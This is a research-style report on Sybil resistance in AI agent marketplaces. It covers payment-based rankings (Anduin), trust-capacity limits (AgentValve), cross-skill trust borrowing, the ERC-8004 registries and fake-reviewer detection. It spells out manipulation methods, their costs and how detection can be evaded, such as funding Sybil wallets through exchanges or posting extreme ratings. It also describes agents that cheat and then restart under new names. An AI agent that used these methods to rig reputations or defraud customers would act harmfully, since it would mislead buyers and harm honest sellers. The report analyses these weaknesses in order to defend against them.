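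PathRank ranks nodes by the length of the shortest path from the buyer. According to Loiseau, it is both value- and rank-Sybil-proof. A Sybil can get no closer to the buyer than its owner's earned links allow, and the shortest path to a node that ranks above the owner doesn't pass through the owner. But a shortest path uses very little of the evidence. If Alder and Birch are equally far from the buyer, Birch's 300 satisfied customers give it no advantage over Alder's 40.

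### Ranking providers by payments

A reputation graph is useful only if false links are expensive to create. Ramji and colleagues used their record of 66 million x402 payments to build Anduin, a system that ranks providers by the payments they have received. Nobody can forge a payment from an honest buyer, but someone who owns two addresses can pay from one to the other and lose only the transaction fee, about $0.017 on average. A payment to anyone else costs its full value.

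Anduin starts with the providers that a buyer has paid. It finds other buyers that have paid the same providers, then checks where else those buyers have spent money. A candidate's score depends on how much can flow from the buyer to one of these providers, then to another customer of that provider, and then to the candidate. A Sybil customer can make large fake payments to the attacker's own service, but it joins the route only if it also pays a provider that the buyer has paid.

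This guarantees that if an attacker pays m dollars to outside providers, its service can't score more than m with that buyer, however many Sybils it uses. Those payments again form a cut that everything flowing to the attacker's service has to pass through.

Plain max-flow ranked candidates poorly because the buyer's own past spending limits every candidate's score. For 78% of buyers, several candidates tied, so Ramji and colleagues tried two looser versions. Suppose a buyer has paid a provider $4. One other customer has paid $8 each to that provider and a candidate, and a second has paid them $1 each. Under max-flow, the candidate scores 4. The summed version lets each customer use the buyer's $4 separately, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. The amplified version pools the two $4 shares and lets the larger customer use all $8, which gives 8. The guarantee holds for all three versions.

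To compare the rules, Ramji and colleagues looked at 813 buyers that later paid an established provider for the first time. They checked how often each rule had ranked that provider first, then calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to move its own service up the list for all 813 buyers.

| Scoring rule | Buyers whose next provider it ranked first | Cost of first place for all buyers | Cost of a top-25 place for all buyers |
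|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Spending by customers of the same providers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of customers of the same providers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Max-flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified version predicts choices about as well as counting shared customers and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. The $8,259 cost of an attack is 20% of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers spent in 90 days, so an attacker would need to capture a good part of their business to make a profit.

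A more selective attack is much cheaper. The largest buyer spent $12,612, and an attacker could take first place in its ranking for $291, 2.3% of that amount. A place in everyone's top 25 costs $554, about 68 cents per buyer. If a buyer's agent reads the top 25 listings before choosing, the attacker could buy a place among them and then win the job with a false claim about a rival.

Even these cost estimates may be too high, because Ramji and colleagues treat payments to outside providers as lost, and an attacker that needs those services anyway loses much less. Their proof also assumes that the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer already uses and that no honest customer has paid the attacker's service, so it doesn't cover a seller that serves real customers well before it cheats. The accuracy figures measure only whether Anduin predicted a purchase, so they don't show whether the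 buyer was satisfied.

Ramji and colleagues also tried counting the days on which a customer paid a provider. With this count, the amplified version ranked the right provider first for 25.5% of buyers. Faking loyalty under this rule would take weeks as well as money, but they left it out of the cost comparison because they could not put a price on a day.

### Limiting what an attacker can take

With a ranking, the buyer must still decide how much to pay. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses a trust graph to limit the payment. It builds on Bazaar, a 2011 design that applied max-flow to online marketplaces.

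A buyer can pay a seller only if the paths from the buyer to the seller have enough free capacity. A program on a blockchain checks the paths, transfers the money and reserves that capacity on every link. If the buyer gives positive feedback, AgentValve releases the reserved capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to seller worth the amount of the payment. Neutral feedback only releases the reserved capacity, while negative feedback destroys it.

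Reserving capacity limits the total that buyers can lose to all of an attacker's identities combined. In the freight example, a payment of 1 to any of Alder's 101 identities uses up the only link to all of them, so the other 100 can receive nothing until the buyer gives feedback. Zhang, Luo and Kate tested this with up to 10,000 Sybils. The amount honest buyers could lose grew in proportion to the number of Sybils under rules that counted positive reviews or added up reported sales, but it never exceeded the capacity of the links from honest agents to the attacker under AgentValve.

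That limit applies to the amount at risk at any one time, but an attacker may be able to take that amount repeatedly. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the feedback deadline, AgentValve treats its silence as neutral and releases the capacity. Suppose the limit is $10 and Alder delivers translations with errors that customers discover only months later. Alder could then take $10 in every feedback period, or $120 over twelve periods. Honest work also raises the limit, so a seller can build trust with good service and then cheat for a larger amount.

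Attackers can also pose as buyers and leave false complaints. Negative feedback destroys capacity on every link of a path, including links between honest agents that had no part in the sale. If paths can have up to H links, an attacker that has paid honest sellers $1 can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of trust between honest agents. In tests on a graph built from real Ethereum transactions, the average damage peaked at $3.60 per dollar paid. AgentValve's accounting does not include any useful service or refund the attacker may have received for that dollar.

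Approving a common payment with AgentValve on Ethereum cost about $0.04 to $0.21, or 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment of one cent. A cheaper blockchain would lower this cost, but for now the system suits larger purchases better than the tiny ones that make up most of the x402 market.

### Borrowing trust from another skill

Anduin and AgentValve treat trust in an agent as a single quantity, but an agent can be good at formatting invoices and bad at translating. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied systems that give each agent a separate score for each skill. Since most agents have only a few jobs on record in any one skill, the system borrows evidence from related skills. If there is one related skill, the estimate is

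(n·s + β·m·r) / (n + β·m)

where n is the number of jobs in the required skill and s the average result, m and r are the same for the related skill, and β is the weight given to borrowed evidence.

The formula has a serious flaw. If an agent has never done a job in the required skill, n is zero, β·m cancels, and the estimate is r. One perfect job in the related skill therefore gives the agent a perfect score in a skill it may not have. Reducing β or limiting how many jobs count doesn't help.

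Xia and Wang demonstrated the attack with the published results of 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. Their attacker had perfect results in a note-taking app and no ability to do phone tasks. With β at only 0.1, the system sent it the phone tasks, and the loss compared with choosing the best agent rose from 0 to 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. Dividing the attacker's 24 note-taking jobs among as many as six identities worked just as well, so a Sybil needs almost no record. The attack doesn't require anyone to lie, because all the note-taking results can be real.

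Only one of the four defences that Xia and Wang tried reduced the loss. It stops the system from borrowing evidence for any agent that has never done a job in the required skill, and it brought the loss back to zero. An attacker could get around it by taking and failing one phone task, but then needed 64 perfect note-taking jobs to win the phone tasks. After two or more failures, 64 jobs weren't enough. These results apply to skills where a program can check the outcome, and customers' opinions of a translation would be easier to fake.

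### The cost to honest newcomers

All these rules give little trust to identities with few links, including honest newcomers. In a graph, a newcomer whose only customer trusts it with a capacity of 1 looks exactly like an attacker with one link of capacity 1. A rule that limits the attacker must also limit the newcomer, even if the newcomer is the best translator in the market.

Under Anduin, a new provider has no score until a customer with a connection to the buyer has paid it, and a new buyer sees no scores at all. The tests left out providers with fewer than two customers, so they don't show how a newcomer would fare. Even among established providers, the one a buyer went on to choose was missing from the buyer's list of candidates 9.3% of the time. With 15 days of payment history instead of 90, that rose to 29.5%.

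AgentValve's figures are worse. Its graph of real Ethereum transactions had 1,055 identities and only 1,628 links. Zhang, Luo and Kate picked 100 pairs of identities at random and tried to send a payment from one to the other. In 44 cases, the links couldn't carry the payment by any route. With up to eight paths of at most ten links each, AgentValve approved 50 payments, and the refusals had nothing to do with anyone's conduct. Under the same limits, it approved every payment in an artificial network of 8,192 identities with six links each, so the problem may shrink as the market grows. But a much larger market could still have many agents with only one or two links.

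A new seller can pay to join AgentValve. For a non-refundable fee of $5, say, it gets $5 of capacity from a trusted identity that the system's founders chose. An attacker gains nothing by creating more Sybils, because each dollar of capacity still costs a dollar. An honest seller that makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales has to sell $25 worth of work to recover the fee. Afterwards, trust can build fairly quickly. If ten customers each pay $5 and are satisfied, the seller has $55 of incoming capacity.

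These rules protect honest agents with an established record, since Sybils can't easily outrank them, but they also delay the reward honest newcomers get for good work. That delay matters little for one-cent jobs, but it is hard on an agent that offers something large and rare, such as a $500 translation, because few buyers would give it a first chance. Some delay is useful because it discourages owners from abandoning a bad record and starting again.

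### Proof of personhood and accountable owners

Another answer is to bring back the trusted authority that Douceur thought necessary. Proof of personhood is a credential showing that a distinct person is behind an identity, ideally without revealing who that person is. If each person can get only one, an owner can't create a hundred Sybils that all have credentials.

For AI agents, it makes more sense to let each owner run any number of agents, require each agent to have a credential from its owner, and limit how much influence each owner has than to apply the obvious rule for people, one account each. One person may have good reasons to run a shopping agent, a translation agent and a dozen research agents. On Moltbook, where people run nearly 90 agents each on average, a limit of one agent per person would exclude about 99% of the agents.

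A registry that knows which identities share an owner could treat them as one node. Stannat and colleagues merge identities this way only to calculate the cost of an attack. In the freight example, merging would give Alder and its 100 Sybils a total score of 1 instead of 101. A buyer reading Birch's reviews could also see whether five complaints came from five owners or from one.

However, merging all of one owner's votes would discard real evidence. Suppose a shipping company has 90 offices, each with its own agent, and every office has hired Birch. The company has seen 90 of Birch's translations, which is far more informative than seeing one. Counting one vote would lose most of that evidence, but counting 90 would give 90 votes to a company that wants to harm Birch. A registry could instead publish both numbers, 90 jobs and one owner, and let buyers decide how to weigh them.

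As Ramji and colleagues point out, identity credentials also can't show the quality of a party's service, only who the party is. Alder's owner may be a real person with a valid credential and still deliver bad translations, or agree with another real owner to exchange false praise. People can also rent out their credentials. If each rented for $1, 30 separate reviewers would cost an owner $30, which is too much for a fraud involving one-cent payments but very little for one aimed at a customer that spends thousands of dollars.

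Linking an agent to a person or company that others can sue limits the number of votes and restores the penalties that an anonymous owner escapes. But an authority has to decide who counts as the owner when one person controls several companies, and a public list of owners would show competitors which agents a company uses. The authority could keep the list private and reveal only whether two identities have the same owner, though buyers would then have to trust its answers.

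The opposite problem arises when agents share a payment address, because their histories mix and Anduin's scores become less accurate. Ramji and colleagues suggest giving each agent its own key under the shared account, so that the account identifies the common owner and each agent keeps its own record.

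## Fake reviewers in open registries of AI agents

The public registries under ERC-8004 have none of these safeguards. Registering or rating an agent requires no credential. Every registration and rating is public, so researchers can see what happens to reputations when new identities cost almost nothing.

### How the registries work

ERC-8004 runs on several blockchains, public ledgers that many computers keep jointly, and each blockchain has its own copy of the registries. The Identity Registry gives every agent a number and a link to a registration file, where the owner describes the agent and lists the addresses where others can reach it. Anyone with a wallet, the account that holds a user's digital money, can register an agent by paying a small transaction fee, and may leave the link empty.

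The Reputation Registry collects feedback. A reviewer's wallet sends the agent's number, a numerical value and up to two tags that describe what the value measures, such as quality or speed. The reviewer can add a link to a longer report with proof of payment, but the registry neither requires nor checks the report. A reviewer can later revoke a rating, but the entry stays on the ledger. The standard includes a third registry for independent checks of agents' work, but the main networks had no working copy of it in May 2026.

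The only limit on who may leave feedback is that an agent's owner, and any operator the owner has authorised, can't rate that agent. The registry enforces this by comparing wallet addresses, so Alder's owner can send a few cents to a new wallet and rate Alder from there. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), a guide from a company that runs a website for browsing the registries, confirms that the registry requires no deposit or minimum account age from reviewers.

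Earlier drafts of the standard were stricter. The first, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), required every reviewer to register and to have permission from the agent under review. The agent gave this permission when it accepted a task, before either side knew the outcome. A later draft from Ethereum let unregistered clients leave feedback but still required permission, and it limited scores to between 0 and 100. The version that went live on 29 January 2026 has neither the permission requirement nor the score limit.

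The permission made false accusations harder, because a rival first had to get the agent to accept a task. It did little against false praise, since Alder's owner could authorise as many Sybil wallets as it liked. Now that permission is no longer required, a dishonest agent can't block complaints by refusing to authorise its customers, but Alder's owner can post complaints about Birch without ordering a translation.

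Ethereum acknowledged in its draft that Sybil attacks were possible even with the permission, and it expected others to build systems that judge the reviewers. The live registry helps such systems a little by averaging scores only from reviewers the reader lists, so the purchasing agent can leave out reviewers it doesn't know. But if it knows none of Alder's 40 reviewers, it has to trust strangers or do without a score.

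### Who is registered

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers the registries on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from their launch to 13 May 2026. The researchers collected 173,473 registrations and more than 150,000 feedback records.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
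| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Most of these agents have little more than a number in the registry. On Ethereum, 53% have no registration file, and on Base, 37% have none. Most agents on BNB Smart Chain do have a valid file, but few list a service. The same stock description of a trading agent is used for 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain.

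The number of owners is harder to establish. The top 1% of wallets hold 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum but only 12.1% on BNB Smart Chain. Ownership looks more evenly spread on BNB Smart Chain, but one person can hold many wallets. The agents with the stock description could belong to thousands of customers of one platform, or to one owner with thousands of wallets. Concentration can also have an innocent explanation. For example, an account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses.

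Researchers counted the owners of agents on Moltbook and found that each had nearly 90 agents on average, enough to outvote Alder's 40 customers by more than two to one. Nobody can make the same count for ERC-8004, because its registries record which wallet owns an agent but not who controls the wallet.

Later figures for Ethereum suggest that registrations grew faster than use. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* reports that Ethereum had about 34,000 registered agents by 9 June 2026 and that 95% had never received feedback. Of the 1,652 that had, 89% had a single reviewer. OB-David also found that registered agents seldom rate one another and that most feedback comes from ordinary wallets. These wallets may belong to people or to unregistered programs, so the finding doesn't show how much of the feedback people wrote.

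### Moving an average with one rating

Suppose that Birch's 300 ratings are in the registry, with an average of 92 out of 100, which corresponds to its 4.6 stars. Alder's owner wants to lower that average to 50. In general, an agent has n ratings with mean m, and the attacker adds one rating x to reach a target t. The new mean is (nm + x)/(n + 1). Setting this equal to t and solving for x gives

x = (n + 1)t − nm

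For Birch, x = 301 × 50 − 300 × 92 = −12,550. No honest reviewer would give such a score, but the registry accepts any value between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸. More honest ratings hardly help, because the attacker can simply submit a more negative score. The most-rated agent in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

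A sensible reader ignores impossible scores. Quicknode's website, for example, counts only values from 0 to 100 with tags that suggest a quality score. The attacker then needs several ratings. If it adds k ratings at the maximum, vmax, the new mean is (nm + k·vmax)/(n + k). This reaches t when

k ≥ n(t − m)/(vmax − t)

and the attacker needs the smallest whole number that satisfies this. For an agent with 20 ratings, an average of 80 and a target of 90, that is 20 × 10/10 = 20. The attacker needs as many fake ratings as there are honest ones.

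Lowering a high average takes fewer false ratings than raising it. If the minimum score is zero, an attacker needs n(m − t)/t ratings of zero, again rounded up, to lower the average of n ratings from m to t. Lowering the same agent's average from 80 to 70 takes 20 × 10/70, or three ratings, while raising it from 80 to 90 takes 20. Honest ratings tend to lie near the top of the scale, so a false accusation can move the average much further than false praise can. Limiting scores to a fixed range therefore still leaves good agents in a market exposed to slander.

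The median, the middle rating when all are in order, is harder to distort with fake ratings than the mean. Suppose the 20 honest ratings all lie between 75 and 85. As long as there are fewer fake ratings than honest ones, the median stays in that range, and a rating of −12,550 has no more effect than a rating of zero. Ten fake ratings of 100 would raise the mean from 80 to 86.7, but they couldn't raise the median above 85.

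The median is less reliable when customers disagree. If ten honest reviewers give 0 and ten give 100, the median is 50, and a single fake 100 moves it to 100. The mean would rise only to 52.4. Ratings on Base are split in a similar way, with clusters at 100 and near zero. The median also offers little protection when an agent has very few ratings. If an agent has one honest rating of 80, a fake rating of 100 raises both the mean and the median to 90.

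### The price of a rating

The median cost of submitting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. The researchers used a score of 90 as an example trust threshold, and the median agent needed one fake rating to cross it. The 20 ratings in the bounded example would cost $1.10 on Ethereum and about $0.05 on Base.

The researchers compare the cost of a rating with the payments that agents receive. Among agents on Base with at least one x402 payment traceable to that agent alone, the median total was $0.70, 259 times the cost of a rating. That ratio overstates the attacker's profit, since a rival who ruins an agent's score won't capture all its income. But even 1% of $0.70 is more than twice the cost of a rating. The real totals may be higher, because the researchers left out payments to wallets shared by several agents and payments through escrow, an account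 that holds the buyer's money until the job is done.

### Averages that mislead without a liar

Averages in the registry can be meaningless even if everyone is honest, because reviewers use the same value field for quality scores, yes-or-no answers, response times and revenue in dollars. Suppose 20 customers give Birch an average of 80 for quality, and 20 monitoring programs truthfully record a 1 to show that Birch is reachable. Birch's overall average falls to 40.5. If instead one reviewer had truthfully reported $1,640 in revenue, a typical value for the revenue tag on Base, the average would have risen from 80 to 154.

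Readers can request the average rating for one tag, but tags have no fixed scale. Among 19 ratings on Ethereum with the tag "review", the median was 4 and a quarter were 86 or higher, so some reviewers probably scored out of 5 and others out of 100. A customer who gives Birch five stars may lower its score, and an honest agent can't prevent this by doing better work.

### Ratings without evidence of a customer

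The standard lets reviewers attach proof of payment or a reference to the task, but they almost never do. The share of feedback with neither was 98.7% on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100% on BNB Smart Chain.

Missing evidence doesn't make a rating false, so the researchers also searched for payments that reviewers might not have mentioned. They checked whether each reviewer's wallet on Base had ever sent USDC, a digital dollar, through the kind of transfer that x402 uses. Only 6.2% of the wallets had, and they accounted for 5.1% of the feedback. The test counts a payment to anyone, even if the reviewer never paid the agent it rated, but it misses customers who paid in another way or from another wallet. It is also of little use for judging monitoring services, which can truthfully report that an agent is offline without buying anything.

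Other figures are harder to explain as honest feedback. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no registration file at the end of the study, so a buyer couldn't have learned from the registry what these agents did or how to contact them.

The text of some reviews is just as uninformative. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) records a privacy score of 100 for an agent on Base on 5 February 2026, with the comment "Audited implementations of ERC-8004 lead to higher confidence in deployments." Quicknode also shows that a different agent on Ethereum received the same score and the same comment, word for word, a day later. The comment praises the standard and doesn't mention either agent. Two matching entries don't prove fraud, but a language model that reads only one of them might take it for a customer's opinion.

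If scores reflected quality, an agent with ratings on two blockchains should score about equally well on both. The researchers found 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. The rank correlation between their two scores was 0.05, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. For 28 agents on Ethereum and Base it was 0.14, which is also indistinguishable from zero in such a small group. Nearly all the scores on BNB Smart Chain were between 90 and 100, which makes a strong correlation less likely, and agents were matched across blockchains using their own unverified statements. Still, an agent's score on one of these blockchains was almost no help in predicting its score on the other.

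### Grouping reviewers by their first funder

A new wallet can't pay transaction fees until somebody sends it the blockchain's own currency. The researchers traced each reviewer to the wallet that first funded it. If one wallet had funded two reviewers, directly or through another reviewer, they treated both as part of one coordinated group. They also merged groups on different blockchains when the same address had funded them.

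They then removed all feedback from these groups to see what was left. The table gives ranges where the paper's main text and appendix differ.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 74% | 59% | 91% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 37–41% | 96% | 93–95% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal | 16% | 72–78% | 87–89% |

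If the flags are right, most scores on BNB Smart Chain and Base have no independent support. On Ethereum, most rated agents would still have some feedback without the flagged ratings, but those ratings favour the agents that buyers are most likely to consider. Among rated agents with a valid file and a service, 81% had flagged feedback. For those that also had unflagged feedback, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 15.9 points, so a service with only genuine ratings would look worse by comparison.

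On BNB Smart Chain, flagged feedback lowered the scores of agents that also had unflagged feedback by about 10 points. This could be slander, but one large group there simply gave 70 in most of its ratings, which lowers the average of any agent that others rate highly.

### Would the method flag ordinary customers?

The method assumes that accounts with the same funder have the same owner. However, many people get their first digital money from an exchange, a company that sells it for ordinary currency, and an exchange may pay thousands of customers from the same wallet. Suppose 600 unrelated people review agents, and 200 of them withdrew their first funds from one exchange wallet. The method would flag those 200 as a coordinated group.

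The researchers excluded smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, from the list of funders. But exchanges, which the paper doesn't mention, commonly pay customers from wallets that aren't smart contracts, so unrelated customers of one exchange could still be grouped together. Joining groups across blockchains could make this error larger, since an exchange may use the same address on all three. The flagged percentages are therefore better read as the share of reviewers with a common source of funds than as the share of frauds. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how many ordinary users' wallets, in a sample of the same size, also share a first funder.

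The evidence of coordination is strongest where reviewers share a funder and also rate agents in similar ways. On BNB Smart Chain, one wallet funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about 74% of all the feedback there. They gave a score of 70 in 73% of those ratings and wrote 6,295 in their busiest 24 hours, which 20 unconnected reviewers would be unlikely to do by chance. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with one funder wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of those ratings were 100.

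Much of the remaining evidence on Ethereum is weaker. By the paper's figures, flagged reviewers there wrote roughly three ratings each, compared with about eleven for the others. Throwaway wallets would produce that pattern, but so would ordinary customers who reviewed an agent once or twice.

The ratings with proof of payment raise another doubt. On Base, flagged reviewers gave 713 of the 770 ratings that had it. The researchers take this as a sign that the proof is worthless, because reviewers can enter anything they like. But when they traced 669 payment codes in feedback on Base, 668 led to real payments into the escrow account of a marketplace for agents, so at least about 600 of the flagged ratings must cite a real payment. Some of these reviewers may have been genuine customers whose wallets had a common funder. Others may have copied a stranger's payment code, or belonged to an owner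 who paid its own agent through the escrow. The funding data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The method also misses some coordinated reviewers. In the clearest case on Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 were inactive after that. The researchers found this group by tracing the contract back to its operator, but the rule behind the main percentages leaves out reviewers whose first money came from a contract.

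Excluding exchanges would create a similar gap. Alder's owner could open an exchange account and withdraw a few cents to each of its new wallets, which would then look like the wallets of 20 separate customers. The exchange knows which account made each withdrawal, but the public ledger doesn't show it. But a detector that includes exchanges flags honest people.

### Proposed repairs

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends several changes to the standard, none of which the researchers have built or tested. One, a standardized test of whether an agent is live, would hide placeholders from buyers. The others concern feedback.

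| Proposed change | What it would hinder | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Give each tag a unit and a range that the registry enforces | Extreme values, and averages of unrelated quantities | Post many ratings within the range |
| Use the median or drop the most extreme ratings, and limit each reviewer's influence | A single extreme rating, or many from one wallet | Open more wallets |
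| Require a payment or a completed task behind each rating | Reviews from wallets that never hired anyone | Buy from its own agent |
| Make influence more expensive, for instance with a deposit that a reviewer loses after a successful dispute | Cheap campaigns with many ratings | Pay, if the prize is large enough |
| Group reviewers by funder or verified identity and limit each group's influence | Many wallets under one owner | Fund each wallet from a different source |

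Enforcing a range for ratings is the easiest improvement, and it would prevent attacks that use one enormous number. Limiting how many ratings each reviewer can give is also worthwhile, because one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. Neither change makes false ratings expensive, because an attacker can still create 20 wallets and rate from each.

Requiring evidence of a payment would help more. The simplest version is for the registry to check that the reviewer's wallet had paid the agent's registered wallet before the rating. This would stop a rival from giving Birch bad ratings without hiring it. Alder's owner could still raise Alder's score by paying and rating it from the owner's own wallets, unless the score also depends on where else those wallets have spent money, as Anduin's does.

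The requirement would also reduce honest users' privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, a proposal to extend ERC-8004, warns that public feedback already lets anyone reconstruct who uses which agent, how often and with what results. A trading firm might prefer not to leave a review if competitors could use it to learn which agents the firm relies on. Anonymous credentials could let a reviewer prove that it meets a condition, such as having paid, without revealing its identity. But they would also remove some of the public links that researchers now use to find coordinated reviewers.

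Limiting each funder's influence brings back the problem with exchanges. If 200 honest customers of Birch were first funded by the same exchange wallet, the registry might give them the combined influence of one customer. The researchers also want to extend the ban on rating one's own agent to every wallet in the owner's funding group. If Birch's owner used that same exchange, none of the 200 could rate Birch. Verified identities would avoid this error, but they require the kind of authority that ERC-8004 was meant to do without.

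### The case for publishing raw signals

Ethereum's defence is that the standard never promised a trustworthy score. The draft describes its contribution as "to make signals public and use the same schema", and leaves others to decide how to interpret them. A good argument for this division of work is that every attacker would target a single official formula, and a mistake in it would affect every reader. With raw data, several companies can compete to find fraud, and outsiders can check their work. The study of fake reviewers was possible only because the ratings and the wallets behind them are public.

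Some of these services exist, including Quicknode's website, which gives less weight to wallets with little history and counts how many different wallets have rated an agent. Another, Helixa, ignores the registry's average and calculates its own score. Such filters stop the crudest attacks, but an attacker can prepare wallets months in advance. Giving less weight to wallets with little history also discounts honest reviews from new buyers.

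The defence is weaker where the raw data lack information that no formula can restore. A scoring service can discard a rating of −12,550, but it can't determine whether a "review" of 4 meant 4 out of 5 or 4 out of 100, or confirm a purchase if the reviewer left no trace of one. The live version also provides less of a common schema than the draft promised, because it no longer puts every score on the same scale. Typed tags and a recorded payment would give scoring services data they could use while still leaving the formulas to them.

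### Does anyone act on these scores?

Nobody has measured how often agents check ERC-8004 scores before choosing whom to deal with, or how much the scores affect that choice. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* documents the ratings but not their effect on sales, and it leaves open whether manipulation has caused anyone a loss. Most registered agents offer no service through the registry, so the scores may have few readers. Agents may also do much of their business with each other without leaving a rating on any blockchain.

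Fake ratings cost so little that they could be profitable even if they sway few buyers. Suppose Alder makes a profit of a fifth of a cent on each one-cent job. Twenty fake ratings on Base cost 5.4 cents, so 27 extra jobs would cover them. If 1,000 buyers compare Alder with its rivals, the attack breaks even once 2.7% of them choose Alder because of its score.

Birch is worse off than that calculation suggests. If buyers ignore the scores, fake ratings don't hurt Birch, but its 300 satisfied customers don't bring it new business through the registry either. If buyers trust the scores, Birch benefits from its record only until a rival spends a few cents on fake ratings.

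## Escaping a bad record by leaving, restarting or buying an identity

A cheat can also escape the consequences of true reports. A bad rating reduces an agent's future business only under its current name, so even a perfectly accurate record does little to deter an agent that will soon leave the market or can return under another name.

Suppose that an agent can gain 5 by cheating a customer once, that good standing is worth 2 a round, and that the discount factor is 0.95. If cheating ends the agent's business for good, it loses

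2(0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 38

so cheating is a bad deal. But the agent loses the 38 only if it would have stayed in the market and can't earn the same income under another name.

### Cheating just before leaving

If the agent will leave after two more rounds, keeping its good standing is worth only 2(0.95 + 0.95²) = 3.7, so it does better by cheating, which gains it 5. Customers who knew it was about to leave would refuse to deal with it in its last rounds, and cooperation would unravel from the end, as in a donation game with a known last round. In practice, customers seldom know, because an owner can decide weeks ahead to shut an agent down and keep using its good name until the last day without telling anyone.

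*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2010) found signs of this behaviour in the feedback histories of eBay sellers. Sellers got more negative feedback just before leaving than their lifetime average, and those with worse reputations were more likely to leave. Some may have cheated because they planned to go, but others may have run into trouble, sent orders late and then closed, and feedback alone can't separate the two. A seller's first negative rating turned weekly sales growth of 5% into a decline of 8%, while later ones had much less effect. Later ones also arrived 25% faster, perhaps because a seller with one bad mark has less left to protect.

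### Starting again under a new name

An agent that can change its name can escape a bad record without leaving. If customers treat newcomers as well as they treat agents in good standing, the agent in the example can cheat for 5, return under a new name and lose nothing. Image scoring has this weakness because a player whose score has fallen to −1 can return as a newcomer with a score of zero and get help again.

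The market can stop this by making newcomers worse off. Suppose newcomers don't earn the 2 a round at first. If this lasts two rounds, a cheat that restarts loses 3.7, which is less than the 5 it gained by cheating. If it lasts three, the cheat loses 2(0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³) = 5.4, which is more than it gained.

Honest newcomers have to wait just as long. They lose 5.7 of a lifetime value of 40, or 14%, by going three rounds without income, and an agent built for a three-round project would earn nothing. The wait also has to be longer when a cheat could take more. If cheating gains 20 instead of 5, newcomers must wait 15 rounds and lose 54% of their lifetime value. If cheating gains more than 38, no waiting period is long enough to deter it.

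*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) proves that a market can't avoid this cost as long as names are free. In its model, a large population plays a Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Each round, newcomers replace a share α of the players. Everyone can see all past actions under every name, so nobody can lie about anyone, but any player can take a new name.

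In theory, one rule would let the players trust newcomers: everybody defects for good after anyone's first defection. A single mistake or malicious player would then end all cooperation. A sturdier rule is "paying your dues", under which established players often defect against newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. After one round of this, the newcomer counts as established. The average payoff is then

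1 − α/(2 − α)

instead of 1, ignoring the small cost of mistakes. If 10% of players leave each round, the loss is about 5%, and if 25% leave, it is 14%. Friedman and Resnick showed that no other stable rule does much better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Established players must be better off than newcomers, or they would cheat and restart, and nobody can tell a restarted cheat from a real newcomer. The cost could be high in a market where owners create agents for a few jobs and then discard them.

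Friedman and Resnick found that dues are more efficient when newcomers give something to established players than when newcomers are limited to low-stakes dealings. On eBay, for example, new sellers may have to accept lower prices. In the worked example, a new translation agent could work at cost for three rounds instead of sitting idle. It would still lose 5.7, but its customers would gain that amount.

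Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, simulated a market that charges no dues, with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random and a third followed a planned attack. Buyers found out 14 days after a purchase whether the seller had cheated, and always reported it truthfully. The table gives a cheat's average profit as a percentage of an honest seller's profit under five reputation systems.

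| System | Cheats at random | Is honest for 45 days, cheats for 15, then restarts | Is honest in small sales and cheats in large ones | Always cheats and keeps restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen (buyers use only their own experience) | 122% | 139% | 146% | 5,573% |
| Beta Reputation System (buyers pool their reports) | 63% | 59% | 126% | 229% |
| TRAVOS (own experience first, then reports) | 58% | 74% | 225% | 310% |
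| Yu and Singh (own experience first, then reports) | 82% | 270% | 200% | 263% |
| Basic Trunits (sellers put units of trust at risk in each sale) | 0% | 101% | 35% | 292% |

Sellers that cheated and then restarted under a new identity earned more than honest sellers under every reputation system tested. An honest seller kept 25% of the price as profit, while a cheat that shipped nothing kept all of it, so a cheat could earn more with just over a quarter of the sales. The restarting cheats also offered products they couldn't supply, which made honest sellers harder to find. The simulated market was harsh, with two dishonest sellers for every honest one. Each figure comes from a single run, although Kerr and Cohen report that results varied little between runs.

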